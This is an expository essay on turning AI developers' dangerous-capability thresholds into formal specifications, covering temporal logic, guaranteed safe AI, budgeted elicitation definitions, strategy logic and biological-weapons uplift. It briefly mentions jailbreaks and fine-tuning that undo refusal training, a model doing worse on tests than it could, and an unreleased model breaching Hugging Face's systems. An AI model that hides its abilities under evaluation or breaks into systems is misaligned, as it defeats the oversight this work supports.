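# Specifying dangerous AI capabilities for formal verification

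## Formal specifications and dangerous-capability thresholds

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its *formal specification*, a statement of what the system must or must not do, written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Chip designers routinely use formal verification, and software engineers have used it to find bugs and security holes.

AI developers and legislators describe the dangers of AI in ordinary English. They publish *capability thresholds*, which describe abilities that require a developer to add extra safeguards. One such ability is giving "meaningful" help to a "novice" who wants to make a biological weapon. Some researchers would like to prove that an AI system avoids such dangers, because tests only sample its behaviour. A proof would first require translating the English description into a formula. It is far from clear that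 anyone can do this, and the obstacles differ between hazards.

### A gate with two motors

A simple example is a gate with two electric motors, one that pulls it open and one that pulls it shut. If both run at once, the gate breaks. The *state* of its controller at any moment is which motors are on, so there are four possible states. A *predicate* is a condition that is true or false of a state, object or event, and this gate needs only two: *opening* (the opening motor is on) and *closing* (the closing motor is on). A *trace* is one complete sequence of states and actions that the system could produce. One trace begins with both motors off. Somebody presses "open" and the opening motor starts, then somebody presses "stop" and both motors are off again.

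*Temporal logic* is ordinary logic with extra operators for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The rule for the gate becomes:

always ¬(opening ∧ closing)

The formula means that the two motors are never on at the same point in the trace. Anyone who has the trace can determine whether this is true.

Suppose the engineer first programs the controller so that "open" switches on the opening motor, "close" switches on the closing motor, and "stop" switches off both. A *model checker* is a program that works through every state a system can reach. It starts with both motors off, tries "open", then tries "close", and reaches a state with both motors on. It stops and prints the three states it passed through as a counterexample. The engineer then changes the program so that "open" and "close" each switch off the other motor first. Now the controller can reach only three states: both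 motors off, only the opening motor on, and only the closing motor on. Pressing any button in one of these states leads to one of the same three. Checking nine button presses (three buttons in three states) therefore proves that no trace, however long, reaches the state with both motors on.

A proof covers all the traces of the model, while a test covers only the ones somebody tried. A tester could have pressed "open, stop, close, stop" on the faulty controller for a week and seen nothing wrong.

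*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. The answer is yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample. For the gate, the environment was "anybody may press any button at any time". This deliberately allows more than real users would do, so a rule that holds in the model also holds for them. Such a model is a *sound over-approximation*, which covers every truly dangerous case but also includes harmless ones.

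Soundness is also a property of the checking procedure. A *verifier* is a procedure that proves a specification holds or bounds the probability that it fails. It is *sound* if it never wrongly confirms that a specification is met, though it may still raise false alarms. False alarms hardly matter for a gate, but Seshia and colleagues warn that for a car in rush-hour traffic, an over-approximate environment model would probably produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

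The same machinery carries over to AI agents, language models that act through software tools. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of tool actions, each with the state that precedes it, and a safety property as a temporal-logic formula over the resulting trace. One of their examples is that authentication must come before data access:

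(¬access) until authenticated

(Strictly, this needs the variant of "until" that also accepts a trace in which nobody ever logs in and nobody ever reads the data.) Other logics add probabilities, so an engineer can require that the chance of both motors coming on is below one in a million. *Hyperproperties* compare several traces, so they will matter for any harm that consists of a difference between two situations.

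Translating English into such formulas is hard even when the English is clear. In their survey of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a standard planning language kept the original meaning, although the models mostly produced valid syntax. They give most of their main claims their lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Graders in those tasks could compare the models' output with a correct translation, but no such reference exists for a phrase like "meaningful help to a novice".

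No logic supplies the meaning of its basic predicates. A verifier can check *opening* because a closed relay makes it true. An engineer can just as easily write "always ¬harmful", which is valid syntax, but the verifier can't check it until someone specifies which states are harmful.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to give AI systems guarantees of this sort. Their architecture has three parts:

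- a *world model*, the mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings, from which one can work out what would follow from a given output;
- a *safety specification*, which states in terms of that model which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the model.

The gate had all three, though its world model was small and easy to overlook. An AI system that talks to the public needs a much larger one. Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs, such as "the answer never contains this string". It cannot check what happens after somebody reads the answer, and most of what people fear from AI happens then.

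Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot fill the gap. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of release. Testing evidence also rests on assumptions that can stop being true. A million safe miles suggests that a self-driving car fails less than once per million miles, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. Those drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

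A proof's guarantee is also limited by the accuracy of its world model, as acknowledged in the paper. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, even a flawless proof guarantees only about a 37% chance that the specification holds.

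Human beings are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating them as the gate's users were treated above, by allowing each person a set of possible behaviours and proving the property for every one. This works well for accidents but badly for misuse, because a set wide enough to cover every possible user includes an expert who can build the weapon unaided, which makes "nobody builds the weapon" false whatever the AI does. The claim people want to check is about the difference the AI makes, which requires a different kind of formula.

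They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. That seems right, but people might not be able to audit a model that is good enough for planning, and the model might not contain anything that corresponds to "novice" or "harm".

For the specification itself, the paper gives a ladder of eight levels, ordered by how much safety each would give if it worked:

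- Level 0: no specification.
- Level 1: human judges go by their intuitions.
- Level 2: a specification in natural language, which a black-box AI interprets.
- Level 3: hand-written formal specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to express.
- Level 4: a logical formula on top, with trained neural networks deciding some of its predicates.
- Level 5: specifications that an AI composes from parts and humans audit in full.
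- Level 6: hand-written formal specifications of comprehensive safety properties.
- Level 7: a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in every context.

The specification "The AI never causes harm" would belong at Level 6, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet ready to be written formally. They call "harm" a vague predicate, with edge cases where people dispute whether anyone was harmed. Some proxies for harm are easier to specify, but a proxy that tracks harm in normal conditions can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the proxy.

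Their near-term examples are all lower-level: a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Seshia and colleagues give similar advice for cars. Nobody knows how to specify correct recognition of a pedestrian, but it is easy to specify that the car must keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. This requirement applies to the whole car, whatever its vision component does. So one way to deal with a hazard that is hard to formalise is to specify a different property elsewhere in the system.

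### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

Whether the something else is any use depends on a distinction that Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave drew in the 1990s for software in general, most fully in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). A *requirement* is a condition that people want to hold in the world. A *specification*, in their narrower sense, is a condition on the machine at its interface, stated only in terms of things the machine can sense or control. *Domain assumptions* are claims about the world that a proof takes for granted and cannot itself establish. The three must fit together like this:

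domain assumptions, specification ⊢ requirement

That is, the requirement must follow logically from the assumptions and the specification taken together.

The requirement for the gate is that the motors never tear it apart. The specification is that the controller never switches on both relays at once, and the domain assumption is that a motor runs only while its relay is on. If a relay's contacts weld shut, its motor keeps running after the controller has switched it off, and the gate breaks even though the controller meets its specification. The proof is still correct, but it covers only how the controller switches the relays.

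Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware that had been taken for granted in the proofs. One remedy, from Seshia and colleagues, is to have the system derive assumptions sufficient for it to meet its specification, then monitor whether they hold while it runs. A car can monitor the speed of nearby vehicles, but it is harder to see how a language model could monitor whether its user has a laboratory.

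In the DNA synthesiser example, "this machine never makes a sequence on the list" is a specification at the interface, while "no one causes an epidemic with this machine" is a requirement. Deriving the requirement from the specification means assuming that the list covers every dangerous sequence and that no one can assemble a dangerous sequence from harmless pieces. Biologists have to assess these assumptions, because a theorem prover does not check whether they are true.

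### What the thresholds say

Capability thresholds fall on the requirement side of this distinction. The most detailed public set is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two levels for each category of danger. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes "High" capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented pathways. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

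A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, once connected to equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention".

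Other developers use similar language. Dalrymple and colleagues summarise the third level of Anthropic's 2023 scheme as covering systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" over non-AI baselines. Anthropic has since set separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" mark the point at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

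California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk more numerically, as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. But the model must "materially contribute" to that incident, and one of the listed ways is by giving "expert-level assistance" with a weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for such laws, adopts the statute's definition by reference.

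It helps to see what the formula would be for. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that has reached High. As a rule about OpenAI's own conduct, that is easy to write in temporal logic:

always (deployed(m) ∧ high(m) → safeguarded(m))

*Deployed* is a good predicate because it can be checked against a release log. *Safeguarded* is worse because the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *High* is the hardest of the three to define. It is also a claim about what a model *can* do, which cannot be determined from a single trace. The table lists some phrases in these documents that have no agreed predicate.

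| Phrase | Where it occurs | What a predicate would need |
|---|---|---|
| "meaningful" assistance | OpenAI, biology, High | a measure of assistance and a cut-off |
| "novice" | OpenAI, biology, High | a test that sorts people; the gloss, "a basic relevant technical background", leaves "basic" and "relevant" open |
| "substantially" increase | Anthropic, 2023 | a probability of misuse with the AI, another without it, and a ratio |
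| "without human intervention" (or "autonomously") | OpenAI, biology and cyber, Critical | a list of the human acts that count as intervention |
| "many hardened" systems | OpenAI, cyber, Critical | a number and a list of systems |
| "materially contribute" | SB 53 | a theory of causal contribution and a cut-off |

Some of these vague phrases could easily be made precise. "Meaningful" could be defined as ten percentage points more chance of success, and "novice" as a person with a biology degree and no laboratory experience. OpenAI has nearly done this in one place, where Critical self-improvement can mean a generational model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, but the requirement that this happen "sustainably for several months" is still imprecise.

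Stipulating a number makes the formula exact, but it fixes only the cut-off. The specification must also define what the ten points measure, which requires a world model that includes novices trying to make a weapon with and without the system. The choice of number also needs the kind of argument that Jackson and Zave's scheme requires, showing that staying below it keeps the world safe.

### How a threshold gets decided

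At present, people judge from test results whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in its forthcoming model Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. That result does not fit a predicate, which must be either true or false. Treating "cannot rule out" as a reason for precaution is sensible and resembles a sound over-approximation, except that nobody has shown that the evaluations would catch every dangerous model.

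By 1 September, OpenAI had firmly concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and *Path to Astra* designates it the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI explained that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". The 2025 framework uses the phrase "without human intervention". OpenAI presumably means the same thing by both phrases, but they are not equivalent, because a model that needs a person's guidance at every second step satisfies the newer one and fails the older one. A verifier would treat them as two different properties. The difference has large consequences because the 2025 framework provides that OpenAI will halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

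Of the specification levels, this procedure comes closest to Level 1, human judges, though these judges have far more than intuition to go on. The threshold's text also omits the tests that inform them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, says that the framework does not discuss the details of its capability evaluations. OpenAI does ask that a category be "measurable", meaning that evaluations can measure capabilities that "closely track" the potential for severe harm. A capability measured this way is an *indicator proxy*, a measurable quantity that tends to accompany the hazard but neither implies it nor rules it out.

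The wording may soon change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In July a separate, unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dates back to 2023. The September designation of Astra still used the existing threshold.

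One proposal from OpenAI would make thresholds much more exact. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, have suggested *perplexity* as one shared measure of capability. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better, and anyone with the model and an agreed body of text can compute it. "Perplexity below this number" is therefore a well-defined predicate, but it is only an indicator proxy. Inferring anything about pathogens or power grids from it would require a long chain of domain assumptions that nobody has written down.

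More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries discussed the broader state of AI assurance at a conference in April 2025. In the resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) write that the present science of building trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks". Their glossary separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"), which is roughly the difference between meeting a specification and meeting a requirement. They also use "verification" to cover qualitative justifications as well as guarantees, a much weaker sense than the one used in model checking.

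In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. For now OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

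## What it means to specify that a model can do something

The gate's formula was only about what the motors did, whereas *high(m)* in OpenAI's deployment rule is about what a model *can* do. This difference makes *high(m)* difficult to specify even before anyone tries to define words like "novice" or "meaningful".

### Behaviour, propensity and capability

When users ask a language model for phishing emails, the model's *behaviour* is what it does on a particular trace, such as refusing one request. Its *propensity* is how often it complies in ordinary use, perhaps once in 10,000 requests. Its *capability* is what somebody could get out of it with enough effort. A model that has never written a phishing email, and almost never would, may still be able to write an excellent one. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and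 propensities as what it *tends* to do.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the two notions different mathematical shapes. For capability they use a standard curve from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits:

Pr(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so the chance of success is one half when θ equals b, and more ability never lowers it. Too much of a propensity can do as much damage as too little, so for propensities they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a hill-shaped curve with the ideal range in the middle. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The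 second option has the highest average payoff, at $15 compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third, but an overcautious model would take the first and a reckless one would take the third, even if both can do the arithmetic.

In tests on six families of language models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted behaviour better from propensities and capabilities together than from either alone. A low score therefore doesn't show by itself that a model lacks a capability. They note that a model with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Such a model might do better after a little retraining.

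Most specification languages constrain behaviour. Dantas and colleagues report that temporal logic dominates the literature on specifying AI agents. In its most common form, *linear temporal logic*, a system satisfies a formula only if all its traces do. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) points out that such a logic cannot express possibility.

The formula "Always ¬X" can express one kind of impossibility, that nobody ever gets X out of the model on any trace. But the usual sampling method gives every token (word fragment) in the model's vocabulary a nonzero probability, so any text of feasible length could appear. If X is the production of such a text, no model sampled this way satisfies the formula.

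Adding probabilities helps, because a model might well satisfy "the chance of X in a conversation is at most one in 10,000". But this statement describes the model's propensity, since the chance depends on who is talking to the model and what they ask. If the users change, the statement can become false even though the model is the same. A capability claim has to cover the best that anyone could do with the model.

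### A definition with a budget

Saying that model M can do X must mean more than that M does X on some trace. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, show why with an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM produces any given 200-token answer about once in 10⁹⁴⁰ tries. If one such trace were enough, UNIFORM would be able to do any task that can be done by producing text, including passing the bar exam.

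The obvious fix is to require success with probability at least p. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, uses a definition of this sort. It groups tasks by the model's chance of solving them within a computing budget: those it has practically no chance of solving, those it can solve reliably, and those in between. A task counts as reliably solvable if the model's chance is above a floor, which separates stable capability from lucky guesses.

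However, the chance of success depends heavily on how people use the model. According to Harding and Sharadin, it can change when people put worked examples in the prompt, prompt the model to reason step by step, or even split the text into tokens differently. "Jailbreak" prompts get answers to requests that a model would otherwise refuse. It would be odd to say that the model gains an ability whenever someone rephrases a question, so the definition should cover all the ways of asking. *Elicitation* means using prompting, tools, scaffolding (the software around a model) or further training to bring out what a model can do.

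The elicitation also needs a limit, because "further training" without one could turn M into a different model altogether. With a budget B, the definition becomes:

can(M, X, B, p) ⇔ ∃e [cost(e) ≤ B ∧ Pr(M succeeds at X under e) ≥ p]

In words, there is some elicitation e within budget B under which M succeeds at X with probability at least p. X is usually a class of tasks, such as adding two-digit numbers, and the probability is over both the random draw of the task and the randomness in the model's output.

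The order of "some" and "every" affects what a specification means. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentence "Every agent can prevent a breach", which could mean that all the agents can prevent the same breach or that each can prevent a different one. Similarly, "some prompt gets the model through every task" is a stronger claim than "for every task, some prompt gets the model through it". The weaker claim allows a different prompt for each task, and that prompt could simply contain the answer.

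Denying the capability turns the formula around:

¬can(M, X, B, p) ⇔ ∀e [cost(e) ≤ B → Pr(M succeeds at X under e) < p]

Saying that a model cannot do something is a claim about *every* elicitation within the budget, whereas one good elicitation, run often enough to measure its success rate, establishes that it can. The gate's model checker only had to try nine button presses, but a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary accepts about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of exactly 100 tokens, even before anyone adds tools or training. A finite number of failures is at best statistical evidence that the model lacks the capability, and a proof would have to work from the network's weights instead of running the prompts. This asymmetry fits OpenAI's move from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion about Astra.

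### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can find security flaws. The task is to name the faulty line in a program with one planted flaw, and p is 50%. The testers try four elicitations.

| Elicitation | Total cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asking plainly | $10 | 3% (it usually refuses) |
| The best prompt from a week's search | $5,000 | 24% |
| The same prompt, plus a tool that runs the program | $20,000 | 46% |
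| Fine-tuning on 3,000 solved examples, plus the tool | $150,000 | 72% |

We assume for now that no other elicitation exists. The model cannot find flaws with a budget of $10,000 or $100,000, because the best success rates are 24% and 46%, but it can with $200,000. The testers start from the same weights in all three cases.

The other parameters also affect the result. If p is 40%, the model passes at $20,000. If outsiders can use the model only through an interface that does not allow fine-tuning, they cannot reach 50% on any budget. They could also fail to reach it if they can fine-tune the model but cannot give it the tool. If the task is only to name the faulty file, the week's best prompt might be enough.

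The result is a curve showing the best success rate available at each budget. The curve never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows everything a smaller one does. A threshold specifies one point, and the test is which side of the curve that point is on. A developer would tell readers more by publishing the curve than by publishing only the result of that test.

If there can be more than four elicitations, the table gives only a lower bound on the curve. For example, a student might spend $300 on experiments a month later and find a prompt that succeeds 55% of the time. That would mean the model could find flaws on a $10,000 budget all along, and the developer's verdict that it couldn't was false when it was issued.

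The student's prompt cost $300 to find but costs almost nothing to type, which also raises the question of what cost(e) should include. If it includes only the cost of using e, then denying a capability means claiming that no string of text would bring it out, even strings that nobody would realistically find. If it also includes the cost of finding e, it depends on who is looking and how lucky they are.

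### Strategies in alternating-time temporal logic

For decades, computer scientists have had a logic for stating what an agent can do. Alur and colleagues developed *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) for systems whose behaviour depends partly on an environment they do not control. ATL represents such a system as a game, and its main new symbol is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a set of players. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ eventually *goal* is true if the players in A have a strategy that reaches the goal whatever the other players do. A strategy is a rule for choosing the next move based on the game so far.

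One of their examples is a railway crossing with two players, a train and a controller. The train begins *outside* and may stay there or ask to enter, in which case it is *waiting*. The controller may then refuse, delay or grant the request. A train that is *permitted* to enter may go *inside* or give up its permission.

In an older logic that has only "on some trace" and "on every trace", the train can get inside, because there is a trace on which the controller grants the request. Alur and colleagues call this "collaborative possibility". But ⟨⟨train⟩⟩ eventually *inside* is false, because the controller can refuse every time. The formula ⟨⟨train, controller⟩⟩ eventually *inside* is true.

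A program can find these answers by working backwards. For the train alone, it starts with a set containing only the goal, *inside*, and repeatedly adds every state from which the train can force the next state to be in the set. It adds *permitted*, because the train moves next and can enter. It does not add *waiting*, because the controller moves next and may refuse. It does not add *outside* either, because the train can only stay there or go to *waiting*. No other states can be added, and *outside* is not in the set, so the train cannot get inside on its own. The running time is proportional to the size of the game, but the number of states typically grows exponentially with the length of the system's description.

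Aruta and colleagues fine-tuned small language models to translate English into ATL and a richer version of it. The best of these got 84% of the meanings right, and the best commercial model got 86%. These scores are far higher than those for planning languages in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, but the benchmarks are too different to compare directly. The example sentences also name their players and goals explicitly ("The drone can guarantee that it will return to base"). So in a threshold, "can" may be easier to translate than the predicate after it.

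To use ATL for language models, someone has to decide who the players are. It makes more sense to make the person doing the eliciting the player, and put the model's weights into the rules of the game, than to make the model a player. If the model is a player free to output any text, the formula ⟨⟨model⟩⟩ eventually X is true whenever *some* text would bring X about. Its truth then depends on what the output channel allows and not on the weights, so it is true of UNIFORM as well.

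The model's random sampling then needs a place too. If chance is an opponent, a single unlucky refusal in a million defeats the strategy, and if chance is an ally, any fluke counts as a success. A probabilistic version of the operator avoids both extremes:

⟨⟨elicitor⟩⟩ with probability ≥ p, eventually (X ∧ spent ≤ B)

This is the budgeted definition again, but the elicitation is a strategy that can respond to what happens, for example by rephrasing a request after a refusal.

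In ATL, "the attacker cannot force X" is sometimes weaker than "the guard can prevent X", and a safety specification usually needs the second. Suppose an attacker picks one of two doors while a guard simultaneously picks one to lock. The attacker has no strategy that guarantees getting in, but the guard has no strategy that guarantees keeping the attacker out. Alur and colleagues show that neither player may have a guaranteed strategy when players move simultaneously, but that one of them always does when they take turns.

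Basic ATL also ignores what the players know. A novice can type any string that an expert can, so the two have the same strategies. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) interprets the operator to mean that the players "can identify and execute a strategy", and the novice fails to identify one. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) uses a version of ATL in which a strategy must work on every path that the players consider possible. In one of its examples, two agents do not know how to make sure that they collide, even if they want to.

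This version offers a way to handle the student's prompt. Typing an undiscovered magic string would not count as a strategy, because the tester cannot know that it works. A search method would count if it worked on every model consistent with the tester's evidence. However, Alur and colleagues show that checking ATL formulas is generally undecidable when players have only partial information, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case.

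### Success if the model tried

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from an old and much-disputed analysis of human ability, on which a person can do whatever they would do if they tried, and adapt it to AI models. They first describe what they take to be the working assumption among machine-learning practitioners, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under at least one set of background conditions (a prompt, a sampling method and so on). This matches the budgeted definition except that it sets no budget.

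They object that a model can succeed by coincidence. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model correctly answers 57, but nobody would call this addition. They therefore add a condition, so that a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when the best explanation of its output is that it was aimed at X. They call producing such output "trying", without implying that models have intentions.

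They also propose a test for whether a model is trying to do a task. The output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. If the user changes 23 to 24 in the example above, the answer remains 57, so the model was not trying to add. To evaluate a capability, they run many tasks under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail the test, and check whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest.

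If only attempts can count as successes, the chance of success splits into two factors:

Pr(success) = Pr(tries) × Pr(succeeds | tries)

The practitioners' definition uses the left-hand side, and Harding and Sharadin use the last factor. The split helps explain several familiar techniques. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to try the right task, while step-by-step reasoning improves its chances once it tries. Refusal training mostly lowers the first factor.

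They acknowledge that their test has limits. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the wording also changes the task. In other cases, a model's outputs alone are not enough to determine what it is doing, and someone has to examine its internals.

### Hard cases

The definitions differ on cases that matter for thresholds. UNIFORM's lucky success is the easiest case. A reliability floor excludes it, ATL excludes it because a strategy must also work when luck is bad, and Harding and Sharadin exclude it because random output does not track the task.

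Random guessing can meet a specification that allows many retries. A generator of random digits has about a 63% chance of opening a four-digit lock within 10,000 tries, so it "can" open the lock if the budget allows that many. This verdict is correct but uninteresting, because rolling dice would work just as well. The right value of p also depends on the hazard. Harding and Sharadin remark that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may worry if there is even one situation in which the model does it.

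Coincidence in Harding and Sharadin's broader sense is more awkward. They cite the language model BERT, which scored well on tests of logical inference largely by using crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples designed to defeat those rules. It seems right to say that BERT lacked the general ability. But by their test, a model that recites a memorised recipe for a poison is not working out a synthesis, so it also lacks the general ability to do so, even though whoever asked for the recipe now has it. They allow for a narrower, "deployment-specific" ability in an environment where the model only meets questions it has seen before. A danger threshold would need to cover that kind of ability as well.

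Behaviour and propensity are not enough to specify what a model can do, because a model trained to refuse may never do X in ordinary use but still be able to. Under the budgeted definition, it can do X if some jailbreak or fine-tuning within the budget gets it to. It can also do X under Harding and Sharadin's definition, because refusal training mostly doesn't change whether the model would succeed if it tried. Refusal training changes the weights little compared with the training before it, and further fine-tuning easily undoes it.

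The two definitions disagree about a model with perfect refusal training, meaning that no prompt could get it to attempt X. Harding and Sharadin admit that it seems natural to say the ability is gone, although "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. The budgeted definition is clearer, since under it the model cannot do X if B covers only prompting, but can if B covers enough fine-tuning to undo the refusals.

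The definitions also give different results for a model that refuses 99% of the time and succeeds on 90% of its attempts. Its conditional success rate is 90%, but its success rate per request is 0.9%. Someone who can ask 100 times and recognise a good answer has about a 60% chance of getting at least one, if the requests are independent. The budgeted definition captures this if asking repeatedly counts as an elicitation.

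Whether a model can do something also depends on whether a content filter counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin consider a filter that blocks every harmful output, and conclude that the filtered system lacks the ability but the model inside it retains it. In OpenAI's rule, *high* must refer to the model without the filter. If it referred to the filtered system, adding a good enough filter would make *high(m)* false, and the rule would stop requiring the filter.

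A model may succeed only with an expert's hints. If hints count as elicitation, the budgeted definition includes the expert's fee in the cost, and for $500 the expert could write the answer into the prompt. Harding and Sharadin's test rules out a model that only copies that answer, because its output does not change with the question. The test does not rule out a model that gets a partial hint, such as which method to use, because the model still does real work on each task. ATL can at least record who was needed: ⟨⟨user⟩⟩ eventually X is false, and ⟨⟨user, expert⟩⟩ eventually X is true. It does not record how much each of them contributed.

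If a model does worse when tested than it could, the claim about what it can do is still either true or false under all three definitions, but the test results become poor evidence of whether it is true.

### Whether "some elicitation" is too broad

An objector might say that "some elicitation" has no boundary, because people keep inventing new prompts and tools, and nobody can list them in advance. Fine-tuning makes the boundary even harder to draw. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, because they see only a difference of degree between tuning a model and training another one that starts from its weights. If unlimited further training counted as elicitation, "M can do X" would be true whenever any network of M's size and design can do X, so we would learn almost nothing about M from it.

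A fixed budget makes the claim definite. If fine-tuning may use at most 1% of the computing power used in the original training, then either some elicitation within that limit works or none does, even if nobody knows which. Harding and Sharadin themselves suggest that the computing power needed to fine-tune a capability out of a model could serve as a measure of how hard it is to elicit. The 1% figure is a convention, but many exact claims rest on conventions, such as the standard pressure at which water boils at 100°C.

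I think the reply succeeds in giving the claim a truth value, but it doesn't give anyone a way to find it. The choice of convention also has consequences. A budget in dollars buys more each year as computing gets cheaper, so a model that "cannot" do something today may be able to next year with the same weights. A budget in computing power avoids that problem but leaves out the expert's time. Attackers also don't have to stay within either limit. If they can spend more than B, the model may be judged below the threshold and still be dangerous in their hands. The claim that they won't spend more than B is then a domain assumption. OpenAI's High threshold for biology includes neither a budget nor a probability, so its evaluators have to supply both.

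## Biological-weapons uplift as a comparison between two situations

*Uplift* is the increase in an actor's chance of success from having the AI system, compared with a stated baseline, so it depends on two situations, one with the AI and one without it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about assistance to a "novice", and a model may be able to explain a great deal that the novice could have found in a textbook anyway. Deciding whether a model reaches that threshold therefore requires knowing what the novice could do without the model, as well as what the model can do.

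### Uplift as a causal quantity

Suppose an actor A has a period T in which to reach an *end point* Y, the event that counts as success. Let b be the baseline, meaning whatever tools A has instead of the AI. Uplift can be a difference:

Δ = Pr(A reaches Y within T | do(AI)) − Pr(A reaches Y within T | do(b))

It can also be a ratio:

ρ = Pr(A reaches Y within T | do(AI)) / Pr(A reaches Y within T | do(b))

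The symbol *do* comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means that somebody gives A the AI system, or the baseline tools, and changes nothing else. Without *do*, the formulas would compare people who use AI with people who don't. If chemistry students use chatbots more than poets do, chatbot users will perform better in a laboratory than non-users, even if chatbots don't help with laboratory work.

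Researchers cannot test the same person in both situations, because that person is no longer a novice after the first attempt. They instead run a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly choose who gets the AI. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the difference in their success rates estimates Δ.

### Why a single trace is not enough

A single trace of a novice using a model can neither establish uplift nor rule it out. A novice who succeeds might have succeeded without the model, and if the novice fails, the model might still have raised the chance of success from 1% to 30%.

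The problem is more general than missing information. The gate's rule applied to each trace separately, so deleting some of the controller's traces could never make the controller break it. Deleting traces can make a system violate "no uplift", however. Suppose a system has four equally likely traces. The novice has the AI in two of them and succeeds in one of those. In the other two, the novice has no AI and also succeeds in one. The chance of success is 50% either way, so there is no uplift. If the trace in which the novice succeeds without the AI is deleted, the novice always fails without it, and the uplift is 50 percentage points. Every remaining trace was in the original system, so no rule that checks traces one at a time could accept the original system and reject the new one.

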